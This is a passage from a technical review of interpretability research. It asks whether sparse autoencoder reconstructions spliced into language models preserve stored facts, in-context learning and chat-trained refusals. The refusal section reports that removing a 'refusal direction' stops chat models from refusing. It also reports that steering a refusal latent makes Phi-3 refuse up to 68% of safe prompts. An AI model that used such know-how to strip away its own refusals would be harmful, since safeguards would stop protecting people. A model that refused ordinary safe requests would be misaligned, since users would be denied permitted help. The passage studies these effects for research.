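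A score of zero is also too low to result from lost knowledge alone. All five examples in the continent prompt end with the name of a continent, so a model that couldn't identify the city should still output a continent, and sometimes the right one. If each of its 40 answers independently had a one-in-five chance of being right, the chance of getting none right would be about 1 in 7,500. It seems more likely that the model stopped naming continents or kept giving the same wrong one.

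Another part of the same study gives the strongest reason for doubt. Chaudhary and Geiger mainly tested whether an SAE's latents separate a city's country from its continent. They swapped selected latents from one city into another and checked whether the intended answer changed while the other answer stayed the same. OpenAI's SAE scored about 70%, roughly as well as swapping individual neurons, and the other three SAEs did worse. A supervised method that learns directions for this task scored about 95% in the first seven layers.

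The SAE that scored 1% on plain reconstructions did quite well on countries in these swaps. At layer 1, the model named the new city's country 86% of the time after a country swap, and it kept the old country 82% of the time after a continent swap. If the swaps left out the error term, these figures are very hard to reconcile with that 1%. If the swaps kept the error term, the latents must still have carried the country, or swapping them could not have changed the model's answer. Bloom's SAE kept the country in 52% of continent swaps, close to its 56% on plain reconstructions, which suggests that the swaps left out the error term.

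The dictionary doesn't seem to be broken in general either. Braun and colleagues tested whether the spliced model still preferred the right verb form in sentences such as "The parents are", using 1,000 examples of each of four sentence types. At the same site, both of their end-to-end designs kept between 98% and 109% of the original model's average preference for the correct verb. This rules out a dictionary that ruins everything, but it fits a real loss of facts and a faulty test equally well, because grammar is common and city facts are rare.

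A preprocessing mismatch may have caused the problem. GPT-2 subtracts the mean of an activation's entries before each layer processes it, so software can remove that mean in advance without changing any prediction. TransformerLens, the library Braun and colleagues used to load GPT-2, does this by default, but the usage example for OpenAI's *sparse_autoencoder* turns it off. Chaudhary and Geiger ran their tests in a different library, nnsight. An SAE trained on one version of the activations and then given the other would have an extra error at every token. This explanation is a guess. It would fit the low errors of OpenAI's SAE, but it doesn't explain why only one of the two end-to-end SAEs collapsed.

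Bloom's results raise the same suspicion. At layer 10, the SAE's squared error was about 160 times that of OpenAI's SAE, and the model kept 23% of the countries and 3% of the continents. An error this large is strange because Bloom's late-layer SAEs explained over 90% of the variance on web text. Prompt length isn't the cause, since the five examples and the question total well under the 128 tokens these SAEs trained on. An off-by-one mistake is possible, because Bloom numbers each SAE by the layer after it, while Chaudhary and Geiger number activations by the layer before. The study's main results also label the end-to-end SAEs at layer 5 differently from its appendix (the table above follows the appendix).

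The result for OpenAI's SAE is therefore the most reliable. With reconstructions from this good dictionary at one token, a small model lost about 5% of well-known facts at layer 1 and up to 30% at the worst layer. The figures for the other three dictionaries may reflect the set-up more than the dictionaries themselves.

### Larger models

This has been repeated on a better model only indirectly, in SAEBench (Karvonen et al.). SAEBench runs RAVEL on Gemma-2-2B with the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates that the model handles best. The entities are cities, with their country, continent and language, and Nobel laureates, with their country of birth, field and gender. The test swaps latents at the last token of the name and leaves out the error term, so the model has to answer from a reconstruction. However, SAEBench publishes a score only for edited reconstructions, not for unedited ones.

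The isolation half of the RAVEL score still gives some information about recall. It measures how often the attributes that the edit should leave alone stay the same. A fact that survives both the reconstruction and the edit would presumably have survived the reconstruction alone, so isolation gives a rough lower limit on recall. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an isolation score of 0.74, averaged over five training runs, for one set of SAEs trained on only 50 million tokens at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Plain recall with these SAEs could be anywhere from about three quarters to nearly perfect.

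SAEBench also provides weak evidence that some factual knowledge ends up in the error term. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding the error back made the edits slightly less effective, often lowering the overall score by about 0.02. This is probably because the error still carried traces of the original city, which interfered with the swap.

In its original experiments, *RAVEL* trained an SAE for Llama-2-7B on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity. Every sentence mentioned an entity from the training set, which avoided much of the rarity problem. Even so, the paper warns that an SAE's encoding is truly reversible only if the reconstruction loss is zero. Good results from such a specialised dictionary would also be weak evidence about a general-purpose one, because the same names make up a tiny part of a general-purpose dictionary's training text.

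Unlearning studies could have supplied the missing baseline, because they have to measure what the model can answer before removing any knowledge. In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and kept only those the model got right under all 24 orderings of the four options, which left 172 for Gemma-2B. But they compared the edited model with the untouched one, so their results don't separate the effect of the reconstruction from the effect of the edit.

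They did find that facts can survive the loss of a relevant latent. On one question about antibiotic resistance in bats, setting a latent for evolution and natural selection to zero made no noticeable difference, and the model still answered correctly more than 99% of the time. The answer changed only when they pushed the latent to a large negative value. This is one latent and one question, but it suggests a dictionary could lack a fairly specific direction without the model losing every fact related to it.

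Their filter would also improve a recall test, though it would leave far fewer questions. A model that answers a question correctly under all 24 orderings has almost certainly learned the fact and isn't close to switching answers, so a failure after splicing would be hard to dismiss as a near-tie.

Nobody seems to have published the simple experiment of asking a current model several thousand factual questions, with and without a plain reconstruction, and counting the answers that change. The RAVEL prompts already exist for Gemma-2-2B, and an unedited run would take much less compute than the edits. There is also no good evidence on names of several tokens, on splicing the whole prompt instead of one token, or on answers the model has to write out in full.

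The biggest gap in these tests is that they leave out obscure facts, which a dictionary seems most likely to lose. Chaudhary and Geiger chose single-token cities to give the SAEs the best chance, and a name usually gets its own token because it is common. SAEBench uses the entities that Gemma answers questions about most reliably. Sorting questions by how often their subject appears in the dictionary's training text would show whether recall falls with rarity, and whether a wider dictionary helps.

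## Do in-context learning and other tasks that depend on the prompt survive?

Facts learned in training are partly protected from splicing because the weights still store them. Information that appears only in the prompt, such as the name of a character in a new story, is held only in the activations of earlier tokens. If the reconstructions of those activations drop it, later layers can't get it from anywhere else.

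In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text to predict later text. The best-known form is few-shot learning, where the prompt gives worked examples of a task (hot → cold, big → small) and the model continues the pattern. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader definition, which counts any fall in loss as the context gets longer. Its in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many passages. The score was about −0.4 nats in models of many sizes, as long as they had more than one layer.

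Suppose a model with that score runs on a dictionary's reconstructions:

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.60 | 2.20 | −0.40 |
| Spliced | 2.65 | 2.45 | −0.20 |

Half the gain from context is gone, although average loss at the two positions rose by only 0.15 nats. Delisle and Tan measured loss gaps of about that size in several models, but we can't tell from a gap alone whether it came from a reduced gain from context.

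The score can also mislead in the other direction. If splicing raised the loss to 3.0 at token 50 and 2.3 at token 500, the score would be −0.7, which looks like better in-context learning even though the model got worse at both positions. It therefore makes sense to report both losses. The dictionary's training passages should also be longer than 500 tokens, or the score may just reflect the same failure that GPT-2's SAEs had on long children's stories.

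### How induction works, and where a splice can break it

In induction, the simplest kind of in-context learning, a model that has seen "A B" once predicts B the next time A appears. Olsson and colleagues illustrate this with the opening of *Harry Potter*. When a model acquires induction during training, it gets much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed every earlier "Mrs" in the text.

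Induction needs two attention heads in different layers. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel, each moving its own information between tokens.

1. At B, a head in an earlier layer copies in information about the previous token. B's activation now includes a marker for "preceded by A".
2. When A appears again, a head in a later layer searches the earlier tokens for that marker.
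3. It finds B and copies B's identity to the current position, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

A dictionary on the residual stream between those two layers has to preserve the marker at B, the identity of B, and the identity of the second A. The marker is probably the hardest to preserve, because A could be any token in the vocabulary, so each marker is rare. A splice before the first head only has to preserve the tokens' identities. After the second head, the prediction of B has already reached the current position. The same model could therefore keep induction with a splice at one layer and lose it with a splice a few layers away.

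Attention can also magnify a small error. The later head scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of a vector from the current token with a vector from the earlier one. If reconstruction keeps 80% of the relevant signal on both sides, the score keeps only 64% of its strength. The head then converts scores into shares of attention using exponentials. Suppose B originally scores 7 points above each of 99 other tokens:

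$$\frac{e^{7}}{e^{7}+99} \approx 92\% \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \frac{e^{0.64 \times 7}}{e^{0.64 \times 7}+99} \approx 47\%$$

Losing a fifth of the signal at each end roughly halves the attention on the right token.

However, models have several induction heads, and a story usually repeats its characters' names many times, so one bad reconstruction needn't make the model fail. The layer where the reconstruction is spliced in may matter too. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that in Llama-3-8B, reconstruction errors introduced at later layers grew less before reaching the output than errors introduced earlier. The difference between layers was much smaller in GPT-2, so this isn't a general rule.

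It is also unclear how much in-context learning depends on induction. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. Their evidence for large models is mostly correlational. They suspect that induction heads also match similar tokens, not just identical ones. If so, a dictionary could preserve exact copying while damaging this looser matching.

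### What dictionaries on attention outputs keep

Induction relies on attention to move information, so dictionaries trained on attention outputs are a natural place to look for it. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the attention outputs of each layer of GPT-2 small. In layers 5 and 6, which contain induction heads, the SAEs recovered 85% and 82% of the loss, with about 20 active latents per token.

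These figures are lower than the 98.8% for Gemma-2 2B's residual stream, but removing one attention layer's output does far less harm than removing the whole stream, so 82% recovered could still mean a very small loss gap. An attention layer does many things, though, and the missing 18% could reflect slight damage to each of them or the loss of most of its induction.

Evidence from the latents themselves is more encouraging. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds that each represent a particular token being next by induction. They closely studied one for "board" in a two-layer model. If "board" has followed "black" earlier in the text, the latent activates when "black" appears again. Strong activations nearly always fitted this pattern. In a million tokens, the pattern held at 68 places where the latent was inactive. A manual check found that "board" was clearly the wrong prediction at all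 68, and that the text often supported induction for some other token more strongly.

The dictionary kept a distinction between two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2. The latents most closely tied to one head suggested that it needed a match of at least two tokens. Kissane and colleagues checked this on the original model with repeated random tokens. That head's attention to the right token rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 as the match got longer, while the other head's attention was already at 0.7 with a one-token match.

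But if the dictionary represents induction with one latent per predicted token, it may not cover many tokens. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and Kissane and colleagues report hundreds of induction latents. A model can copy a rare surname it has just seen because the rule works for any A and B. A dictionary with no latent for that surname would have to build the prediction out of other latents or leave it in the error term. We could test this by splicing the dictionary into a model reading repeated text, then comparing the loss on the second copy for common and rare tokens. (Random tokens would make the purest test of induction, but they are also unlike anything in the dictionary's training text, so a failure on them would be harder to interpret.)

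### Choosing the right name

The most thorough test of a task that depends on the prompt uses indirect object identification, the name-completion task that exposed hidden damage in Deshpande's SAEs. Given a prompt like "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small first detects that "John" occurs twice. It then directs attention away from "John", and a final group of attention heads copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

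Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, replaced the activations of each group of heads with reconstructions. They then measured the logit difference, the log-probability of "Mary" minus that of "John", and divided it by its original value:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{average logit difference on reconstructions}}{\text{average logit difference of the original model}}$$

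The original difference averages about 3.3, which makes Mary 27 times as likely as John. A sufficiency of 0.5 would still leave Mary about five times as likely, so this measure can detect damage well before the wrong name becomes the more likely one. It doesn't detect a third word becoming more likely than both names. GPT-2 gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in about 99% of sentences, but its top prediction is correct in only 91%.

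It is hard to judge a score like this without knowing what a good dictionary could achieve, so Makelov and colleagues built a supervised one for comparison. They described each sentence by its two names and their order, then averaged the activations over all sentences that share a value. The direction for "Mary" as the right answer, for example, is

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \text{average activation when the answer is Mary} - \text{overall average}$$

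Each reconstruction is the overall average plus three such directions.

| Dictionary | Training data | Active latents | Measured fidelity | Name task on reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Labelled task sentences | 3 | – | Best |
| Task SAEs | 20,000 task sentences | Mostly under 25 | Most recover over 80% of the logit difference | Good, but below supervised |
| Web-text SAEs | 250 million activations from web text | Mostly 2–12 | Most recover 40–90% of the loss on web text | Notably worse |

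The fidelity figures come from splicing in reconstructions at one site at a time, and a score of zero corresponds to replacing the activation with its average. This baseline is stricter than setting the activation to zero, because the average keeps what the sentences have in common. In an earlier version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) described the task SAEs as "significantly worse, but not catastrophically bad" compared with the supervised dictionaries.

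The supervised result shows that a reconstruction using only three directions can support the task if they are the right ones, so sparsity alone doesn't explain why the web-text SAEs failed. Makelov and colleagues think the training data is responsible, since sentences like these make up a tiny part of web text. That seems right, but their web-text SAEs were also weak by current standards. Between 20% and 90% of the latents almost never became active, and nobody had tuned the SAEs very carefully.

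They also ran the test in reverse, replacing each activation with the overall average plus the error term. If the dictionary captures everything the task needs, the model should do no better than with the average alone. With the web-text SAEs it did do better, which suggests that the error term still contained some information about the names or their order.

Loss on web text was a bad guide to which SAE would do better on tests related to the task. Makelov and colleagues observed that, among SAEs trained on web text, those with fewer active latents generally did better on these tests, even when they recovered less of the loss. They give no figures for this, and the tests included edits to latents as well as plain reconstruction.

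Part of the explanation may be that SAEs tend to learn whichever direction is slightly longer. One of the heads that copies names uses information about both the right name and the repeated one, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. SAEs trained on its activations learned clear latents for most of the right names, but never for more than 22 of the repeated names across a wide range of training settings. The directions for the right names were only a little longer, and when Makelov and colleagues shortened them, the SAEs learned latents for more of the repeated names. A reconstruction could still carry a name that has no latent of its own, but the result is fairly worrying for any information that is both faint and necessary.

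General-purpose dictionaries can work on this task. Kissane and colleagues report that their SAEs for layers 5 and 6 gave faithful reconstructions on the same kind of sentence. They used about 20 active latents for a whole layer's output, while Makelov and colleagues mostly used 2 to 12 for part of a single head. Three of the layer 5 latents indicated whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after the word "and", and GPT-2 does use this information. Changing the names and adding filler text, while keeping the name's position relative to "and", preserved 93% of the logit difference, whereas changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%.

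### Reconstructing a task vector

Few-shot prompts produce a compact representation of the task in the model's activations. Researchers extract it by averaging the activations at the arrows in a middle layer over many prompts of the form "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". When they add this average, called a task vector, to the activation at the arrow in a prompt with no examples, the model tends to do the task. A dictionary that captures few-shot learning should be able to reconstruct the task vector without weakening this effect.

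Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, tried this with SAEs for Gemma 1 2B on 23 tasks, including antonyms, translation, capital cities and picking an item from a list. Plain reconstruction "noticeably reduced" the vector's effect on the loss and used more than ten latents on average, most of them irrelevant to the task.

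They attribute this partly to the task vector being an average of many activations, which makes it unlike the activations the SAE was trained on. If so, the SAE might do better on the individual activations from a real few-shot prompt. They report similar performance when they encode each activation separately and average the codes, which casts some doubt on that explanation. But they seem to have compared the vectors after a further step, which they call cleaning.

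Cleaning starts from the SAE's own code for the task vector and adjusts the latents' strengths $\theta$ to minimise

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\|\theta\|_1$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the model's loss on the correct answers when the rebuilt vector is added to prompts without examples. This removed 50 to 80% of the active latents and kept the vector's effect, in Gemma 1, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Phi-3. Some of the cleaned vectors worked better than the originals.

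So the dictionary's directions can express the task, but the strengths the encoder assigns to them lose much of it. That helps with finding latents related to a task, but it doesn't help a spliced model, which has to run on the encoder's strengths. Cleaning also optimises for the right answers, so it can improve on what the original model was doing. The vector is added to an otherwise untouched activation, so even the plain reconstruction wasn't a full splice.

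Some of the latents that survived cleaning detect a task, and about 97% of their activation falls on the answers in the examples ("cold", "small"). Others carry out the task, and about 90% of their activation falls on the arrows. Removing the detecting latents substantially weakened the executing ones for most tasks. A full splice that lost the detecting latents at the example answers would therefore damage the model's behaviour at the final arrow, several tokens later, even if the reconstruction at that arrow were perfect.

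Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried keeping only the most important components and setting the rest to zero. About 500 were enough for a faithfulness of 0.6, which means 60% of the way from an empty circuit to the full model. The search covered only layers 10 to 17 of 18 and could select error terms as components, so this figure doesn't measure how much of the ability survives splicing.

### The missing few-shot test

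No one seems to have published few-shot accuracy curves for a model running on plain reconstructions. Chaudhary and Geiger included five examples in their city prompts but replaced only the activation of the final city, so the model processed the examples with its original activations.

The experiment would take fairly little compute. It could run Kharlapenko's 23 tasks on a current model with open dictionaries, with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 examples in the prompt, and compare how much the original and spliced models gain over having no examples. If the original model goes from 20% to 80% and the spliced model from 15% to 45%, the gain has fallen from 60 percentage points to 30. With 1,000 questions for each model at each number of examples, the standard error of the difference between the two gains is about 3 points at most.

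If the spliced curve ran parallel to the original but lower, that would suggest general damage or lost facts. A flat curve would mean the model could no longer use the examples. If the curve started lower but caught up by 16 examples, that would mean each reconstructed example carries a weak signal and the model can compensate by combining several.

Running the test with reconstructions only at the examples, and then only at the final question, would show where the information is lost. Separating the tasks by what they require would also help. Naming a country's capital requires a stored fact as well as the pattern, while picking the second item from a list requires only the prompt. If the spliced model failed at capitals but could still pick out list items, the reconstructions would be preserving the information from the examples but disrupting the recall of stored facts.

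## Do refusals and other behaviours from chat training survive?

A chat model starts as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Further training on conversations teaches it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Most open dictionaries are trained on activations from base models. The Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, for example, were trained on the base model's activations on text like its pretraining data.

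Splicing such a dictionary into the chat model gives it activations from different weights and a different kind of text than it was trained on. Web text lacks the template tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins in a chat prompt. Refusals seem to depend on these tokens. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and found that refusal-related latents were most active on the template tokens at the end of the prompt. Removing those tokens sharply reduced the latents' activity.

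### Rebuilding the refusal direction

Most of the evidence concerns a single direction in the residual stream. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that this direction controls refusal in many chat models. One computes it from the activations just before the reply:

$$r = \text{average on harmful requests} - \text{average on harmless requests}$$

Removing the part of the activation along the direction $r$ stops the model from refusing, and adding $r$ makes it refuse even harmless requests. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) reports an audit of this claim, in which adding such a direction made a chat model refuse 99.5% of harmless requests.

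A dictionary that preserves refusals should presumably be able to rebuild $r$. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs could do this on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small, old model. They trained two SAEs on the residual stream about halfway through the model's 24 layers. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real conversations with chatbots. They put both kinds of text into Qwen's chat format, so that both SAEs were trained on the template tokens.

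| SAE's training text | Test text | Active latents | Variance explained | Loss gap (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 | 96.2% |
| Web | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 | 95.1% |
| Chat | Web | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 | 93.7% |
| Web | Web | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 | 97.1% |

Each SAE did better on its own kind of text, although on chat text the two differed by only about one percentage point of loss recovered. (The figures come from just 20 passages of 2,048 tokens.)

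The difference was much larger for refusal. Kissane and colleagues reconstructed the activations for 64 pairs of harmful and harmless requests and subtracted the averages. The decoder's constant vector cancels, which leaves

$$\hat r = W_{\text{dec}}\,(\bar f_{\text{harmful}} - \bar f_{\text{harmless}})$$

where $\bar f$ is the average code for each group. The rebuilt direction is therefore a sum of latent directions, each weighted by how much more active the latent is on harmful requests. The chat-data SAE's version pointed much closer to the true direction.

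They also kept only the latents with the largest weights and refitted their strengths to match $r$ as closely as possible. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to beat a single latent from the chat-data SAE. The chat-data SAE's most heavily weighted latent was active on template tokens at the end of harmful requests. The web-text SAE's top two latents had no obvious connection to refusal. One was often active at the end of the assistant's replies, and the other on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

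Kissane and colleagues suggest the reason is that the Pile contains few harmful instructions, although it has plenty of text about harm. Two more SAEs, trained on activations from the base version of Qwen, support this. The one trained on chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with web text. The training text seems to have mattered more than whether the activations came from the base or chat version, though they tested only one small model and trained one SAE for each combination.

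### A good direction doesn't guarantee refusals

None of these tests count refusals. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component of its activation along $r$ is above 5, and that this component is 10 on every harmful request and 0 on every harmless one. Splicing could then have any of these effects:

| Effect of splicing | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Rebuilt direction | What the model does |
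|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | Exact | Refuses only harmful requests |
| Both fall by 6 | 4 | −6 | Exact | Refuses nothing |
| Both rise by 6 | 16 | 6 | Exact | Refuses everything |
| Both shrink by 40% | 6 | 0 | Right direction, 60% of the length | Refuses only harmful requests |

A shift that affects both groups equally cancels out in the subtraction, so the direction can score perfectly even if the model refuses nothing. The behaviour can also survive when the direction is far too short.

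In real models, the component varies between requests, and refusal may also involve other directions, as the title of *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests. If it does, a dictionary could rebuild $r$ well and still damage something else that refusal depends on.

### Do dictionaries from a base model transfer?

One test found that a base-model dictionary works almost as well on the chat model, though it works poorly on both. Farrell and colleagues spliced a base-model Gemma Scope SAE into both versions of Gemma-2-2B and measured the loss on 409,000 tokens of web text. The SAE raised the loss by 0.863 nats in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model. An increase of about this size cuts the typical probability of the correct token to about 42% of its original value. The test text also contained no chat-formatted requests for the model to refuse.

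Yeo and colleagues also tested SAEs on chat text. They took Gemma Scope SAEs for five middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, trained copies of them further on LMSYS-Chat-1M, and compared the copies with the originals in the chat model. The ranges below cover the five layers, with one SAE spliced in at a time.

| Test text | Clean loss (nats) | Loss gap, original SAEs | Loss gap, chat-tuned SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
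| Web text | 2.859 | 0.128 to 0.314 | 0.075 to 0.329 |
| Harmful requests in chat format | 5.646 | −0.281 to −0.011 | −0.021 to 0.146 |
| Gemma's own replies to ordinary instructions | 0.299 | 0.125 to 0.179 | 0.022 to 0.036 |

On Gemma's own replies, the original SAEs' loss gap was about four to seven times that of the chat-tuned SAEs. The difference is barely visible in the percentage of loss recovered, which was 98–99% for the original SAEs and 100% for the chat-tuned ones. Yeo and colleagues considered the difference unimportant for their work because they selected latents using prompts, not replies. It matters more to someone who wants the spliced model to behave like the original assistant.

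The negative gaps on harmful requests are odd, because they mean that splicing made the chat model better at predicting the user's words. Perhaps the base-model SAE pulls the activations back towards those of the base model, whose training focused on predicting ordinary text. If so, splicing might also weaken behaviours acquired in chat training, but this is only a guess. Loss on the request doesn't measure whether the model refuses it.

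The original SAEs' reconstruction of the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the true direction, compared with 0.98 for the chat-tuned SAEs. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. About 74% of the squared length of the original SAEs' reconstruction lay along the true direction, compared with 96% for the chat-tuned SAEs.

In *Feature Drift*, the broadest study of transfer, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on web-text activations from six base models in the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Switching from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%, so the text again mattered more than the model. For the Qwen2.5 SAEs, unexplained variance rose very little in either step, perhaps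 because Qwen's base models had already been trained on many conversations.

Their explanation is that chat training mostly reuses directions the base model already has and changes when they are active, which they call feature drift. To test this, they ran the same web text through both versions of each model and picked out the tokens where the two activations differed most, about 13–17% of the total. On those tokens, the active latents overlapped by only 10–50%, but the SAE's reconstruction was still closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation was.

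The same measurement also supports a less optimistic reading, because the SAE's squared error was 30–70% of the squared distance between the two models' activations. On the tokens where chat training changed activations most, the SAE's error was not much smaller than the change.

For refusal, Galichin and colleagues looked for latents in a base Gemma-2-2B SAE that were more active on harmful than on harmless requests. They selected one set using the chat model's activations and another using the base model's. With 64 latents, the chat set rebuilt the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.34 for the base set. Only five latents were in both sets. Adding the direction rebuilt from the chat set made the chat model refuse about half of 100 harmless requests, compared with fewer than 5% for the base set.

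A cosine of 0.51 leaves about three quarters of the direction's squared length unexplained, yet a vector with that cosine still caused many refusals, which is another reason not to treat similarity to $r$ as a measure of behaviour. The cosine also doesn't show how much of $r$ a splice would preserve, because a full reconstruction uses every active latent, including those more active on harmless requests.

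### Is there a conflict?

The studies mostly measure different things. A dictionary trained on the base model can score well on variance and average loss in the chat model because most of what the chat model represents, such as grammar and the topic of the text, is also in the base model. Kissane and colleagues' test focuses on refusal, which has little effect on either average.

Sparsity also affects splicing and explanation differently. If a dictionary spreads the refusal direction over 100 latents, a spliced model can still use all of them, so refusals might survive, but a researcher would find them much harder to explain. Krzyzanowski had already found the refusal direction spread over many latents in a Gemma Scope SAE. Yeo and colleagues' figure of 0.86 doesn't contradict this, since it is based on the full reconstruction, however many latents that takes.

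The amount of training probably explains some of the remaining difference, since the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on at least ten times as much text as the Qwen SAEs. But even SAEs from a well-resourced modern release can fail to transfer, as the Qwen-Scope SAE did on the chat version of Qwen3-1.7B.

### How much chat behaviour do the latents carry?

A crosscoder compares base and chat models more directly. It is a dictionary that encodes the activations of both models into one shared code, but gives each latent a separate direction for each model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, using web and chat text, in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025).

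They tested how much of the difference between the models the latents capture:

1. Take the base model's activation and feed it into the later layers of the chat model. The KL divergence from the ordinary chat model gives the starting gap.
2. Replace the base reconstruction inside that activation with the chat reconstruction, but keep the base model's error term. Measure the divergence again.
3. Do the reverse, keeping the base reconstruction and using the chat model's error term.

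On 512 conversations, the second step closed 59% of the gap over whole replies and 78% over the first nine tokens measured. The chat model's error term did slightly better than the latents over whole replies but much worse over those first nine tokens.

This is fairly encouraging for refusals, since the first few words of a reply usually determine whether it is one. But Minder and colleagues left out the first token of each reply, which is often the one that distinguishes "I cannot" from "Here is". Most of the conversations probably involved nothing to refuse, so these percentages describe chat behaviour in general. The second step also adds back the base model's error term, so it isn't a plain splice.

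Minder and colleagues found several refusal-related latents with different triggers, including harmful instructions and stereotypes. About 40% of the latents specific to the chat model were active mainly on template tokens. Using the chat model's true activations only at template tokens, and the base model's everywhere else, worked as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the selected latents at every token. A dictionary that reconstructs template tokens badly could therefore damage much of the chat behaviour while hardly affecting average loss.

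### The cost of steering and the cost of splicing

Many refusal studies use an SAE to steer a model. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) did this with Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. Their SAE had 24,576 latents, with 32 active per token, and was trained on a mixture of web and chat text in Phi's chat format. Holding one latent at a high value increased refusals but also lowered the model's scores on unrelated benchmarks.

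Part of that damage could come from the reconstruction itself. An appendix gives a baseline for checking this, with the reconstruction in place but no steering. The refusal rates below are for prompts from WildGuard, a safety test that includes disguised requests.

| Phi-3 Mini | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
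| Reconstruction, no steering | 66.5% | 66.3% | 85.7% | – | – |
| Two refusal latents held at 4 | 65.8% | 66.0% | 84.5% | – | – |
| One refusal latent held at 10 | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% | 90.7% | 40.6% |
| One refusal latent held at 12 | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% | 96.0% | 68.4% |

Steering caused nearly all the damage. Plain reconstruction lowered MMLU by 2.3 points (95% retention) and raised GSM8K by 3.2 points. Gains in mathematics are rare under a splice, though this one is only about twice its standard error.

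It is less clear how much of the 2.3 points to subtract. O'Brien and colleagues say they added the error term back when they steered. If so, the steered scores include no loss from splicing, and the whole 10.2-point drop at strength 10 comes from steering. If they left the error term out, steering accounts for 7.8 points. They may have left it out, because the scores with mild steering look more like those of the unsteered reconstruction than those of the original model. The conclusion about steering holds either way.

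O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers, so refusals didn't lower the scores. Instead, the steered model chose option C far too often on MMLU. Holding a latent for philosophy at a high value could do even more damage, so the problem seems to be steering in general.

Other steering studies need the same baseline. *REINS* (2026) compares its methods with the original model and includes a control that sets randomly chosen latents to zero. Most latents are inactive on any given token, so zeroing a few random ones usually changes nothing. The control is therefore close to a plain splice if the error term is left out, or to the original model if it is kept.

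### The missing refusal rates

A search found no refusal rates on both harmful and harmless prompts under plain reconstruction. The cells for these rates in the Phi-3 table are blank.

The closest figures come from O'Brien and colleagues, who steered Llama-3.1-8B Instruct very weakly by holding one of two refusal latents at 0.5, a fifth of the strength in their main Llama test. XSTest, another safety test, includes safe prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

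| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | Unsafe refused, WildGuard | Unsafe refused, XSTest | Safe refused, WildGuard | Safe refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.8% | 96.0% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| First latent held at 0.5 | 62.7% | 95.5% | 4.4% | 10.8% |
| Second latent held at 0.5 | 63.9% | 95.5% | 3.9% | 8.4% |

If these runs left out the error term, refusals survived a splice at an early layer almost unchanged, though the boosted latent could have made up for some lost refusals. If the runs kept the error term, they didn't test a splice.

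Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, spliced plain reconstructions into six models and found that the models produced harmful outputs less often. This could be because the models refused more or because they answered less competently.

The direct test would take few resources. The audit in *The price of knowing how a network computes* used 572 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, enough to detect a change of about four percentage points in the refusal rate. The harmless requests are essential because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

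The audit counts a reply as a refusal if its first 12 tokens contain one of 23 phrases such as "I'm sorry". This is reasonable for an intact model, but a damaged one might only repeat the word "the", as Llama did when Yeo and colleagues changed its latents too much. A phrase search would count that reply as compliance, and a good classifier for harmful content would count it as safe. Tests of spliced models should therefore separate refusals, real answers and nonsense.

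## What survives when many layers are replaced or the model writes long answers?

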